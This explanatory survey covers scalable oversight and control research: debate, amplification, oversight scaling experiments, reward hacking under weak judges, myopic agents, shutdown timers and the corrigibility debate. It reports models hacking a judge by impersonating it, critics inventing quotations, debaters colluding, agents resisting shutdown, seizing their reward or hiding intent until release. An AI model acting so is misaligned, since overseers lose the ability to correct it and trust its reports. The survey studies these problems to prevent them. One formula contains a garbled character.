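Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the method as producing a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. Suppose a charity wants to know how much it has spent on travel, and the payments are scattered through 1,000 pages of accounts. The overseer can add up ten numbers, and the first AI can read one page.

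1. The overseer takes ten pages, gives one to each of ten copies of the AI, and asks each copy for the travel spending on its page.
2. The overseer adds up the ten answers.
3. Developers repeat this with many sets of ten pages and train a new AI to give the total for ten pages directly.
4. The overseer gives ten pages to each of ten copies of the new AI, which together cover 100 pages. Developers train the next AI on those totals.

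After one more round, an AI can handle all 1,000 pages, and the overseer has never had to add more than ten numbers. At every stage, the overseer and the helpers together are more capable than the AI they are about to train, so the overseer never has to judge a stronger system alone.

Adding up travel spending is easy to divide into parts, but it is less clear how to divide a question such as whether a legal strategy is wise. Errors also accumulate. If the first AI misreads 1% of pages and nobody catches the mistakes, the total is right about 90% of the time for ten pages, 37% for 100 pages and almost never for 1,000. Amplification therefore needs a way to find mistakes in the helpers' answers.

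### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proposed in 2018, one AI looks for the other's mistakes. Two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and training rewards whichever AI convinces the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a piece of software:

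1. A second AI reviews the change and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes a single step, which calls on a library of existing code.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.
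6. The judge looks up the version number.

The judge has settled the dispute without having to understand the rest of the change. The author could have lied at any step, but the reviewer chooses which step to dispute, so any lie would have to hold up when the reviewer checked it.

Irving and his co-authors also had a mathematical argument for debate. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) states it, if both sides play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time (time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem) can use debate to answer any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if doing so would take an astronomical amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds a measure of how much of a debate's transcript the judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that even complex tasks may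 need very little human judgement.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

Optimal play is a strong assumption because it gives the honest debater unlimited computing power to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem that can arise without it, in which a debater divides an easy question into parts so that one part must be wrong, but neither side can work out which.

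Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn quickly that the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can only refute it by finding a factor, which nobody knows how to do quickly for numbers of this size. Whichever range the honest debater picks, the opponent divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each.

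If only one claim in ten is false at each stage and the honest debater has to guess which, the chance of reaching the false one after six rounds is one in a million. The judge would see a careful argument and an opponent who could not fault it. Such an argument is easy to produce and hard to check, which reverses the advantage overseers were supposed to have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, and that amplification has the same weakness.

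One response, published in 2024 by Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, is to make debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge. This prevents obfuscation, but a software author would have to document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the short debate but change what each side has to do. A prover divides the main claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability that each is true, without having to say where the error is. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the next round divides that subclaim in turn. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability with human judgement. The prover earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's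 errors, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

The estimator can answer the false claim about the large number by stating that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and giving each range a 10% chance of being that one. These probabilities already imply that the number isn't prime. To gain an advantage, the prover would have to point to a range where the estimate is badly wrong, but it can't locate the factor either. It will probably pick an empty range, where the estimator's 90% probability of there being no factor is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps the prover, because it would have to find the hidden flaw itself.

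The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The prover knows the answers.** For a true claim, an honest prover must be able to answer correctly every subclaim that could come up.
- **The argument is stable.** Small errors in the subclaims must have only a small effect on the conclusion.
- **Training works.** It must reach a point where the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover, and the prover cannot do better by changing strategy.
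- **Human judgement is sound.** People must judge the simplest claims correctly.

Stability has a precise definition. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of changing, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most

ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. The drug loses its majority if 100 of those 400 turn out to be flawed. If the flawed studies are a random quarter of the favourable ones, ε is ¼ and the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because a single error overturns it wherever the error falls.

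Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that evidence from many uncertain sources will usually be stable but mathematical proofs often won't be, and they suggest having computers check the proofs. When the only available argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it even if it is true. The protocol then rejects a correct answer but doesn't accept a false one.

With ten subclaims per round, six rounds and a ρ of 4, training needs on the order of 4,000 debates to get a useful signal, compared with a million if the honest side has to guess. But the compute the estimator needs includes the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. In this example, the theorem also guarantees a correct answer 95% of the time only if the first two assumptions each hold for all but about one question in 1.6 million.

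An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the error. People may make systematic mistakes that debaters can exploit, and debaters may hide information in their subclaims. Both problems remain open. Prover-estimator debate is a good answer to obfuscation in principle, but it is far from guaranteed to work for real language models.

### Measuring the gap between overseer and overseen

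In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often a weaker overseer succeeds. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight. They measured each model's general capability by its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about one game in eleven.

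Engels and colleagues also gave each model separate Elo ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in every game. They then fitted lines showing how these ratings changed with general ability. From the lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points above the Guard's:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one secret killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
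| Debate | As judge, pick the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, on one set of questions, more capable judges chose the correct side more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

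These estimates already assume that overseers use the best possible chain of intermediate systems. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. The equations of Engels and colleagues give the following results for an 800-point gap if both sides gain equally from general ability:

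| Steps in the chain | Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | No advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain helps when the game favours the overseer, because each smaller gap is much easier to cross. With too many steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh that benefit. When neither side has an advantage, a chain makes failure more likely. Even the best chain in this example fails two times in three, which would be unacceptable if one failure meant permanent loss of control.

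In these crude games, Engels and colleagues used models prompted to act deceptively rather than models that had learned to deceive. They also assumed that a failure at one step in a chain of oversight doesn't affect the next. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what would happen with real systems. The games are more useful for showing that oversight needs tasks that favour the overseer, and that improvement in AI doesn't automatically provide them.

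### When a critic helps the judge

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. Debate worked best when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so part of its benefit may have come from revealing evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used this set-up, with questions about short stories. Scalable oversight needs judges to become more accurate as the debaters become stronger. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that debate was the only method he and his colleagues had tested in which this happened to a significant degree.

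Elasky and colleagues removed the hidden text. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a second copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model that produced the answer. The critic improved judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale for three pairs of models, and made no significant difference for the other two. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

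A critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that showed no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after receiving the critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but if it holds, developers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical subjects, with copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from a single AI left it roughly unchanged. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Among AI judges, accuracy rose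 from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but 58% is not much better than guessing between two answers. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but this rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

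Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse.

### Training systems to be easy to check

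A judge who does well on a fixed set of answers may still fail during training, when the system has thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried to make this pressure useful with prover-verifier games. Elasky and colleagues describe these games as repeatedly training a "prover" to write solutions that a small "verifier" model can evaluate. The aim is to make reasoning legible, though legible reasoning can still reach a false conclusion.

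In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a strong model is trained on rewards from a weaker judge that never improves. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. Reward hacking means earning those rewards by exploiting the judge's errors. They used maths problems so that they could measure true accuracy, but didn't use the correct answers in the main training runs.

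Without a critic, the model soon learned to hack the judge. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Using the same model as a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The small gain in peak accuracy matters less than accuracy holding up afterward. Outside mathematics, developers often have no correct answers to check against, so they can't tell when to stop training before it starts doing harm.

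Kenton and colleagues had the model set out its solutions in short numbered steps to make them look easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and methods, critics will hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

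Critics trained using the correct answers learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but made only slow progress when their reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Overseers therefore need a helper that finds errors, but as the weaker party they must also be able to recognise that the helper is right.

Other groups have had less success. Kenton and colleagues report that in similar experiments by Wells and others, answers became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that models will become convincing faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. Experiments on maths problems cannot rule this out.

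### Whether the helpers can be trusted

Amplification assumes that the helpers try to answer honestly. If ten copies misread pages at random, they will make different mistakes, which a careful overseer might notice. But if they share a hidden aim, they could all mislead the overseer in the same direction, and the next AI would learn from their answers. Christiano hopes that corrigible helpers would help people keep later systems corrigible, but the first helpers would still have to be corrigible.

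Debate needs less trust, because each side only has to try to win. But Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. This is a particular concern when both debaters are copies of one model, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Advisers that work together to resolve their disagreements have even less incentive to expose each other.

Kenton and colleagues tested models they had instructed to mislead. The model that solved the problems soon ignored the instruction, because correct answers earned more reward. But with the weaker judge, a critic with similar instructions kept inventing errors throughout training. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than an aim learned in training.

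In a chain of overseers, people can check the first AI's work themselves. Further along, they have to rely on each system's judgement of the next, unless they can inspect the overseeing AIs independently, such as by reading their chains of thought. Engels and colleagues treat a model as trusted once it has passed its own step of oversight, so a model that passed by deceiving its overseer would then be responsible for judging every later system.

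## The case for limiting how far ahead an AI plans

Much of the behaviour that people fear from advanced AI would benefit the AI only later. An agent that gathers money, wins people's trust or copies itself to other computers gives something up now for a later gain. Similarly, a model that deceives its overseer so that it can later judge other systems gains nothing from the deception at first. The case for myopia, or limiting how far ahead an AI plans, is that an agent that gives no weight to later gains has no reason to give anything up for them.

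Michael Cohen, who studies the incentives of advanced agents at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that oversight by other AIs can deal with this motive. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, he argued that a capable enough reinforcement learning agent could seize control of its own reward, set it to the maximum, and do the same for every overseer in the chain. This would not take an elaborate conspiracy, because the overseers would only have to let the agent act. People could never offer the overseers more reward than the agent could. But a promise of later reward would have little influence on an overseer that cared only about the reward for its present task.

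### Why a short horizon removes the motive

The paperclip machine blocks its off button because it counts ten steps. If the chance of shutdown after the first step is still 50%, its choice depends on the planning horizon:

| Planning horizon | Expected paperclips if it complies | Expected paperclips if it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 15 | 10 |
| 3 steps | 20 | 20 |
| 10 steps | 55 | 90 |
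| 100 steps | 505 | 990 |

A machine with a two-step horizon loses one step's output by blocking shutdown and protects at most one step's output, so it gains nothing by blocking even if shutdown is certain. Making 1,000 paperclips a step wouldn't change this, since the machine would lose 1,000 to protect at most 1,000. This holds as long as blocking takes a whole step, and a more competent machine might do it faster.

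*Can time preferences make AI safe?* applies the same reasoning to deception. It considers an AI that needs until time t₁ to think of a deceptive plan, which pays off only at a later time t₂. If the AI is an oracle, which only answers questions, and its utility falls permanently to zero before t₂, it can't profit from the plan. If the drop comes between t₁ and t₂, the oracle may even tell people about the plan, as long as it gets an immediate reward for a helpful answer. The argument applies only to slow deceptions, because the AI can still benefit from a lie that earns reward within the next minute.

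### Four ways to shorten a horizon

Designers can set a fixed end date, after which nothing counts. They can use a horizon that moves forward with the agent, so that it always counts the same number of steps ahead. They can give zero weight to everything after the present step. Or they can confine reward to one episode, so that the agent counts everything up to the end of the episode and then starts afresh. With a limit of ten steps for all but the present-step agent, the agents count this many steps, including the present one:

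| Type of limit | At step 1 | At step 8 | At step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date after step 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving horizon | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Present step only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes of ten steps | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The moving-horizon agent may, at any step, give up reward now for a larger reward five steps later. An agent with a fixed end date may do so only in its first five steps, and an episodic agent only in the first five steps of each episode. The agent that counts only the present step never does. It can't work out which actions will prove useful later, so people have to judge each action with the future in mind and reward it immediately. Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind builds on this idea.

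An agent whose planning horizon moves forward with time can abandon its earlier plans. Suppose it considers only the current step and the next, and at step 2 it will be able to give up 10 paperclips in exchange for 100 at step 3. At step 1 it plans to refuse, because step 3 is beyond its horizon. At step 2 it accepts, because step 3 now counts. Anyone who relied on its earlier plan would have wrongly predicted a refusal. An agent with a fixed end date doesn't have this problem, because its horizon doesn't move.

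A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 also makes the future count for less, but it doesn't cut it off, so a large enough future reward can still outweigh a present one. With γ at 0.9, a million paperclips 100 steps ahead are worth about 27 now, which is more than the 10 the machine could make in the present step.

### Holtman's short-horizon agent

The simplest agent in Holtman's paper has a moving horizon. It acts indefinitely, but at every step it builds a new planning world that ends after N steps, so the end keeps moving forward. It learns about its environment in the same way as an ordinary agent, so the short horizon doesn't make its predictions less accurate.

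Holtman gives three safety advantages, and the first is easier oversight. The agent never works to gain new capabilities that would benefit it only after more than N steps. Someone overseeing a long-term planner has to consider whether an innocent-looking purchase of computer parts is the first move in a scheme that will take years. If N covers one hour, the agent will make a sacrifice only if it expects to benefit within the hour, so the overseer has far fewer schemes to consider. The overseer may still be no better at predicting the agent's next move than Deep Blue's programmers were at predicting its chess moves.

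The second advantage is that designers can more easily write a reward function that is safe enough. If the function assigns the wrong rewards to events that can happen only in the far future, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety. It may have one later, because the horizon moves forward with each step. A mistake about events 1,000 steps away would begin to affect an agent with a horizon of 100 after about 900 steps, so the owners would have until then to notice and correct it.

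Holtman's third advantage is that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it. For example, if the agent plans N steps ahead, they could arrange for its supplies to run out in 2N steps, and it would have no reason to address the shortage for the first N. This advantage is less reassuring than the other two because people would need it only after everything else had failed, and the fight might be over within N steps.

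### A timer in place of a button

Holtman's short-horizon agent never stops of its own accord. In 2022, David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, described an agent that maximizes its reward by shutting itself down before a deadline. AI theorists commonly assume that an agent's reward function stays the same forever. Dalrymple's changes with time, so an agent with a clock can follow one function before the deadline and another after it. Its utility is

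U = R₀(s₀, a₀) + R₁(s₁, a₁) + R₂(s₂, a₂) + …

where s and a are the state and the agent's action at each step, and each R is the reward function that applies at that step.

For a task that lasts τ steps, the agent receives the ordinary reward for the task, which must lie between a minimum m and a maximum M at every step. At the deadline, it receives

- 0 if it has shut down
- −C × τ × (M − m) if it is still running

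where C is a constant greater than 1. The quantity τ × (M − m) is the difference between doing the task perfectly and doing it as badly as possible, so the penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain on the task by missing the deadline.

For example, a robot might fold laundry for 10 minutes and earn between 0 and 10 points a minute. If C is 100, the penalty for still running at the deadline is 10,000 points. Even a 2% chance of still running then lowers the robot's expected score by 200 points, twice the most it could earn by folding.

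Dalrymple proves that an optimal agent will shut down in time with probability at least 1 − 1/C, or 99% for this robot, if some course of action guarantees it. An agent whose chance of missing the deadline is above 1/C expects to lose more than τ × (M − m), so even if it did the task perfectly, its expected total would be less than τ × m. It could get at least τ × m by making sure it shut down in time, even if it did the task as badly as possible, so its plan can't be optimal.

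Dalrymple said he had built a shutdown timer, not a shutdown button. An agent with a button may try to cause or prevent a press, but a timer's deadline arrives whatever the agent does. The agent also has no reason to corrupt its clock, because it would then miss the deadline and incur the penalty. But the operators have no say once the agent has started. Dalrymple accepted that this is hardly corrigibility and fits better under bounded optimization.

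He also accepted that the robot might resist early shutdown. If it could make itself safe from interruption by spending 2 of its 10 minutes, doing so would be worthwhile whenever the chance of interruption was above 20%. But if taking over the world needs at least a day, a robot with a ten-minute horizon has no reason to begin. For an agent with an unlimited horizon, even a tiny chance of shutdown threatens all the reward it could ever collect, which might justify an enormous effort to prevent shutdown.

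### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that plans only to the end of the current episode. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If someone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing. If nobody leaves, the episode ends at a time limit.

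BoMAI tries to maximize its reward for the current episode only. It can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximize, so power over the outside world wouldn't help it. An ordinary reward maximizer would take over if it could, to keep its reward at the maximum forever. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would carry on with its task even if it were omniscient and knew how to take over. BoMAI can still be useful, because the operator can leave with whatever it has proposed, such as a new cancer treatment.

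This reasoning depends on BoMAI correctly learning where its reward comes from. BoMAI assigns a probability to each of many models of the world, revises these probabilities as evidence comes in, and plans with the most probable model. Cohen and colleagues describe a dangerous model in which the reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does. If BoMAI planned with this model, it might trick the operator into starting something outside the room that ends with someone altering that number.

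They therefore make BoMAI favour models that need little memory. Before any evidence comes in, each model has a probability proportional to

βˡ

where l is the number of memory cells that the model needs to simulate events during an episode, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The correct model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. The dangerous one has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. If β is 0.1, ten extra cells make a model ten billion times less probable at the start.

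Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards in an episode never depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. Their safety theorem states that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onward, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1

Designers can therefore make the memory penalty severe enough to bring the probability that BoMAI eventually stops seeking outside power as close to 1 as they like. While BoMAI is learning, a human mentor sometimes takes over for a whole episode, though less and less often. A separate theorem shows that, in the long run, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, but they offer this only as speculation.

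The results rest on these assumptions:

- **The truth is among the hypotheses.** BoMAI must start by giving some probability to the true model of the world and to the mentor's true way of choosing actions.
- **Dangerous models need more memory.** Any model that predicts accurately enough but isn't benign must use more memory during an episode than the true model.
- **The equipment works.** No information may leave the room while the door is shut, and nobody may tamper with the computer.

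To satisfy the first assumption, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives, and Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". They offer some evidence for the second assumption. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but it doesn't test the claim about dangerous models.

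The safety theorem also doesn't establish how long BoMAI will take to become safe. Cohen and colleagues think it would quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

BoMAI's reward depends on convincing the operator in the room, so it may offer a persuasive answer that is wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people could recover from this. After finding a faulty answer, a team could use what it learned to judge the next proposal, and could start a new episode to ask BoMAI for the best argument against it. BoMAI would have no incentive to defend its earlier answers, because it seeks reward only in the current episode. This partly addresses the worry that AI helpers would cover for one another.

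BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. The operator would have to recognise the threat and refuse to give in.

### Why a horizon is easier to specify than values

None of these designs depends on a particular goal. Holtman's agent can have any reward function, Dalrymple's timer works for any task whose rewards have known limits, and BoMAI's theorems hold whatever the operator chooses to reward. This is the main reason to think that a horizon is easier to specify than human values. Specifying values requires defining human happiness, and Holtman's imaginary owners got this wrong on their first attempt, when they counted smiles. A horizon requires only a number of steps, a date or the opening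 of a door, and people who disagree about ethics can still agree on whether it has been reached.

A horizon is also easier to check. In a system like Holtman's, an engineer can find the value of N in the planner's code. A system with an end date needs a reliable clock, and *Can time preferences make AI safe?* suggests building one into the hardware, based on a physical process the AI can't alter, such as radioactive decay.

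Designers still need a reward function that is acceptable over the short term, because an agent that looks ten minutes ahead can do harm in that time. But they have less to get right, and people are usually better at judging what will happen in the next ten minutes than in the next century. Giving a trained neural network a short horizon is harder, because a reward function with a short horizon doesn't guarantee that training will produce an agent with one. Thornley's complaint about earlier indifference proposals applies here too.

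### A ban on long-term planners

If capable agents are dangerous because they plan far ahead, governments could decide which systems to forbid based on how far ahead they plan. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes such a rule. It would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Developers could still build weak long-term planners and capable systems with short horizons.

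They want a ban because they think safety tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent given a real opportunity to escape human control during a test might escape. A fake opportunity works only if the agent is fooled, and an agent that recognises the test has a strong reason to behave well until its developers release it. In his interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen warned that researchers could spend years showing that such tricks work on the most advanced agents of the day, and that none of their results would apply to the first agent that saw through them.

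Under a law Cohen also described, legislators would define long-term planning agents, list the capabilities that would let one escape human control, and estimate how much computing power and what kind of training would produce those capabilities. Above that level, the law would ban running algorithms that produce arbitrarily competent plans. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, because he thinks they would not pursue radically superhuman aims however good the imitation became. He conceded that the law would restrict some harmless systems. He said that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build those yet, and that governments should relax the rules once somebody does.

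In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) accepts the concern but objects to measuring danger by the computing power used in training. Much of a modern agent's ability to reason comes from computation it does while running, such as searching through possible plans. Counting that computation too would not solve the problem, because an agent can save the results of one search and use them in another.

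Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a human has to step in. Regulators would allow sequences of T actions once they had enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. They could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as operating another program, and not each word the agent writes while reasoning.

Limiting how many actions an agent can take does not limit how far ahead it plans. An agent with 20 actions left could still choose the 20 that would give it the most power next year. Osogami comes closer to myopia when he suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes within the limit or shuts down, much like Dalrymple's laundry robot. He also acknowledges that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date it has already chosen, and a clean record over T − 1 actions would not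 reveal that plan.

Bengio and Cohen, who co-wrote the *Science* article, have since proposed avoiding agents altogether. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues for a "Scientist AI" that would model the world, including the people in it, without being an agent. The paper lists long-term planning among the capabilities that leading AI systems are rapidly developing.

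In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) still counts myopia among the possible solutions, alongside pessimism, in which an agent judges each action by the worst outcome it considers plausible, and imitating humans. But he says all of these appear to make systems less capable. Developers who adopted them would risk falling behind those who didn't, so he thinks countries will need to coordinate to prevent a race to the bottom.

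## The case that no control system will hold

Some writers doubt that any method, even one that every country adopted, can keep control of a system far more capable than its operators.

### Why corrigibility might be "anti-natural"

Yudkowsky chose the word "corrigibility" and co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced it. He has since argued that corrigibility is "anti-natural" to reasoning about consequences. He defended this view in late 2021, in long written exchanges with two other alignment researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. The exchanges yield roughly this argument:

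1. People will need an AI that can do something drastic, such as stopping anyone else from building a dangerous system.
2. An AI can make plans that powerful only by reasoning about consequences. It has to forecast what will happen, notice obstacles and search for ways around them.
3. People who might stop or correct the AI are an obstacle to nearly any plan, so accepting correction conflicts with this kind of reasoning.
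4. People can train the AI to accept correction only on tasks where it is too weak to fool or kill them.
5. When the AI moves on to powerful tasks, it keeps the parts of its thinking that work together as good planning. Accepting correction isn't one of them.

He concludes that the AI will resist correction the first time its resistance could be fatal.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that accepting correction conflicts with good planning. Nate Soares illustrated this with the task of getting a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. A planner that can deal with fog will also treat people who might fill the room with fog as a problem. Yudkowsky also cites a failed search at his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where staff and workshop visitors looked for a utility function that would let an AI accept shutdown without trying to bring it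 about.

Shah replied that this treats corrigibility as a restraint on an agent that already wants something else. An agent could instead have a goal that makes it welcome correction. His example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from the person's behaviour. Such an agent has its own reasons to ask questions and avoid irreversible steps, and it is still an ordinary maximizer of expected utility.

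Yudkowsky answered that the agent defers only while it is learning. Once it thinks it knows people's preferences, it learns nothing new from a request to stop. That would be fine if it had learned the right preferences, but nobody knows how to set up the learning so that it does. Soares added that people want corrigibility precisely for when they have made such a mistake. Shah agreed that a CIRL agent would eventually refuse to shut down, and has since said it is plausible that accepting shutdown is especially anti-natural.

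Shah conceded less about training. A robot that learns to drive using only blue cars can probably drive a red one, and he saw no strong reason to expect that corrigibility would or would not carry over to powerful tasks. He also found it hard to believe that a person with greatly enhanced intelligence would be unable to help an alien civilization improve its world while staying open to the aliens' corrections. Yudkowsky had already said that he would ask careful questions if he woke up in an alien world, even though he is not corrigible.

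Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialist reasoning was precise enough to predict anything about real systems, and he asked for examples of advance predictions based on it. Yudkowsky compared the idea to probability theory, which nobody judges by its discoveries, and contrasted it with Newton's theory of gravity, which was used to predict Neptune. He thought Ngo should ask how anyone knows that a real system will end up close to the abstraction. That is a fair question, but nobody has a good answer yet for trained language models.

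Holtman points out that MIRI has no proof that corrigibility is impossible. The 2015 paper showed that one approach failed, which leaves other approaches open. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman claims to prove that a safety layer can make arbitrarily advanced agents corrigible in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. Yet he says he might agree, depending on the definitions, that corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning. His reason is that his later agents judge actions by their consequences in a world that isn't the real one, so they can count as non-consequentialist.

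So the disagreement is narrower than it looks. An agent that ranks plans by their real consequences has a reason to resist shutdown. Holtman and Thornley remove that reason by changing how the agent plans or what it prefers. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger as a warning that training may not produce agents with these unusual features.

### Nayebi's proof and his way around it

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does prove an impossibility result, though a narrow one. It concerns agents that maximize a single stream of reward in environments with three features:

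- The agent can shut itself down, after which it earns nothing.
- It can rewrite its reward, so that every later step pays more than twice the most it could honestly earn.
- Some catastrophic states earn it a positive reward by mistake.

No single reward function makes an agent corrigible in every environment of this kind. For example, if honest work earns at most 10 points a step, rewriting earns more than 20 at every step from then on, so an agent that maximizes its total points will rewrite.

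Nayebi's way around this is to give the agent five separate scores and to weight them so heavily in favour of safety that success at the task can never outweigh a violation. The agent maximizes

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

where each U is a score and each α is its weight. These example weights satisfy his conditions:

| What the score measures | Possible values | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a person's approval | −1 or 1 | 45 |
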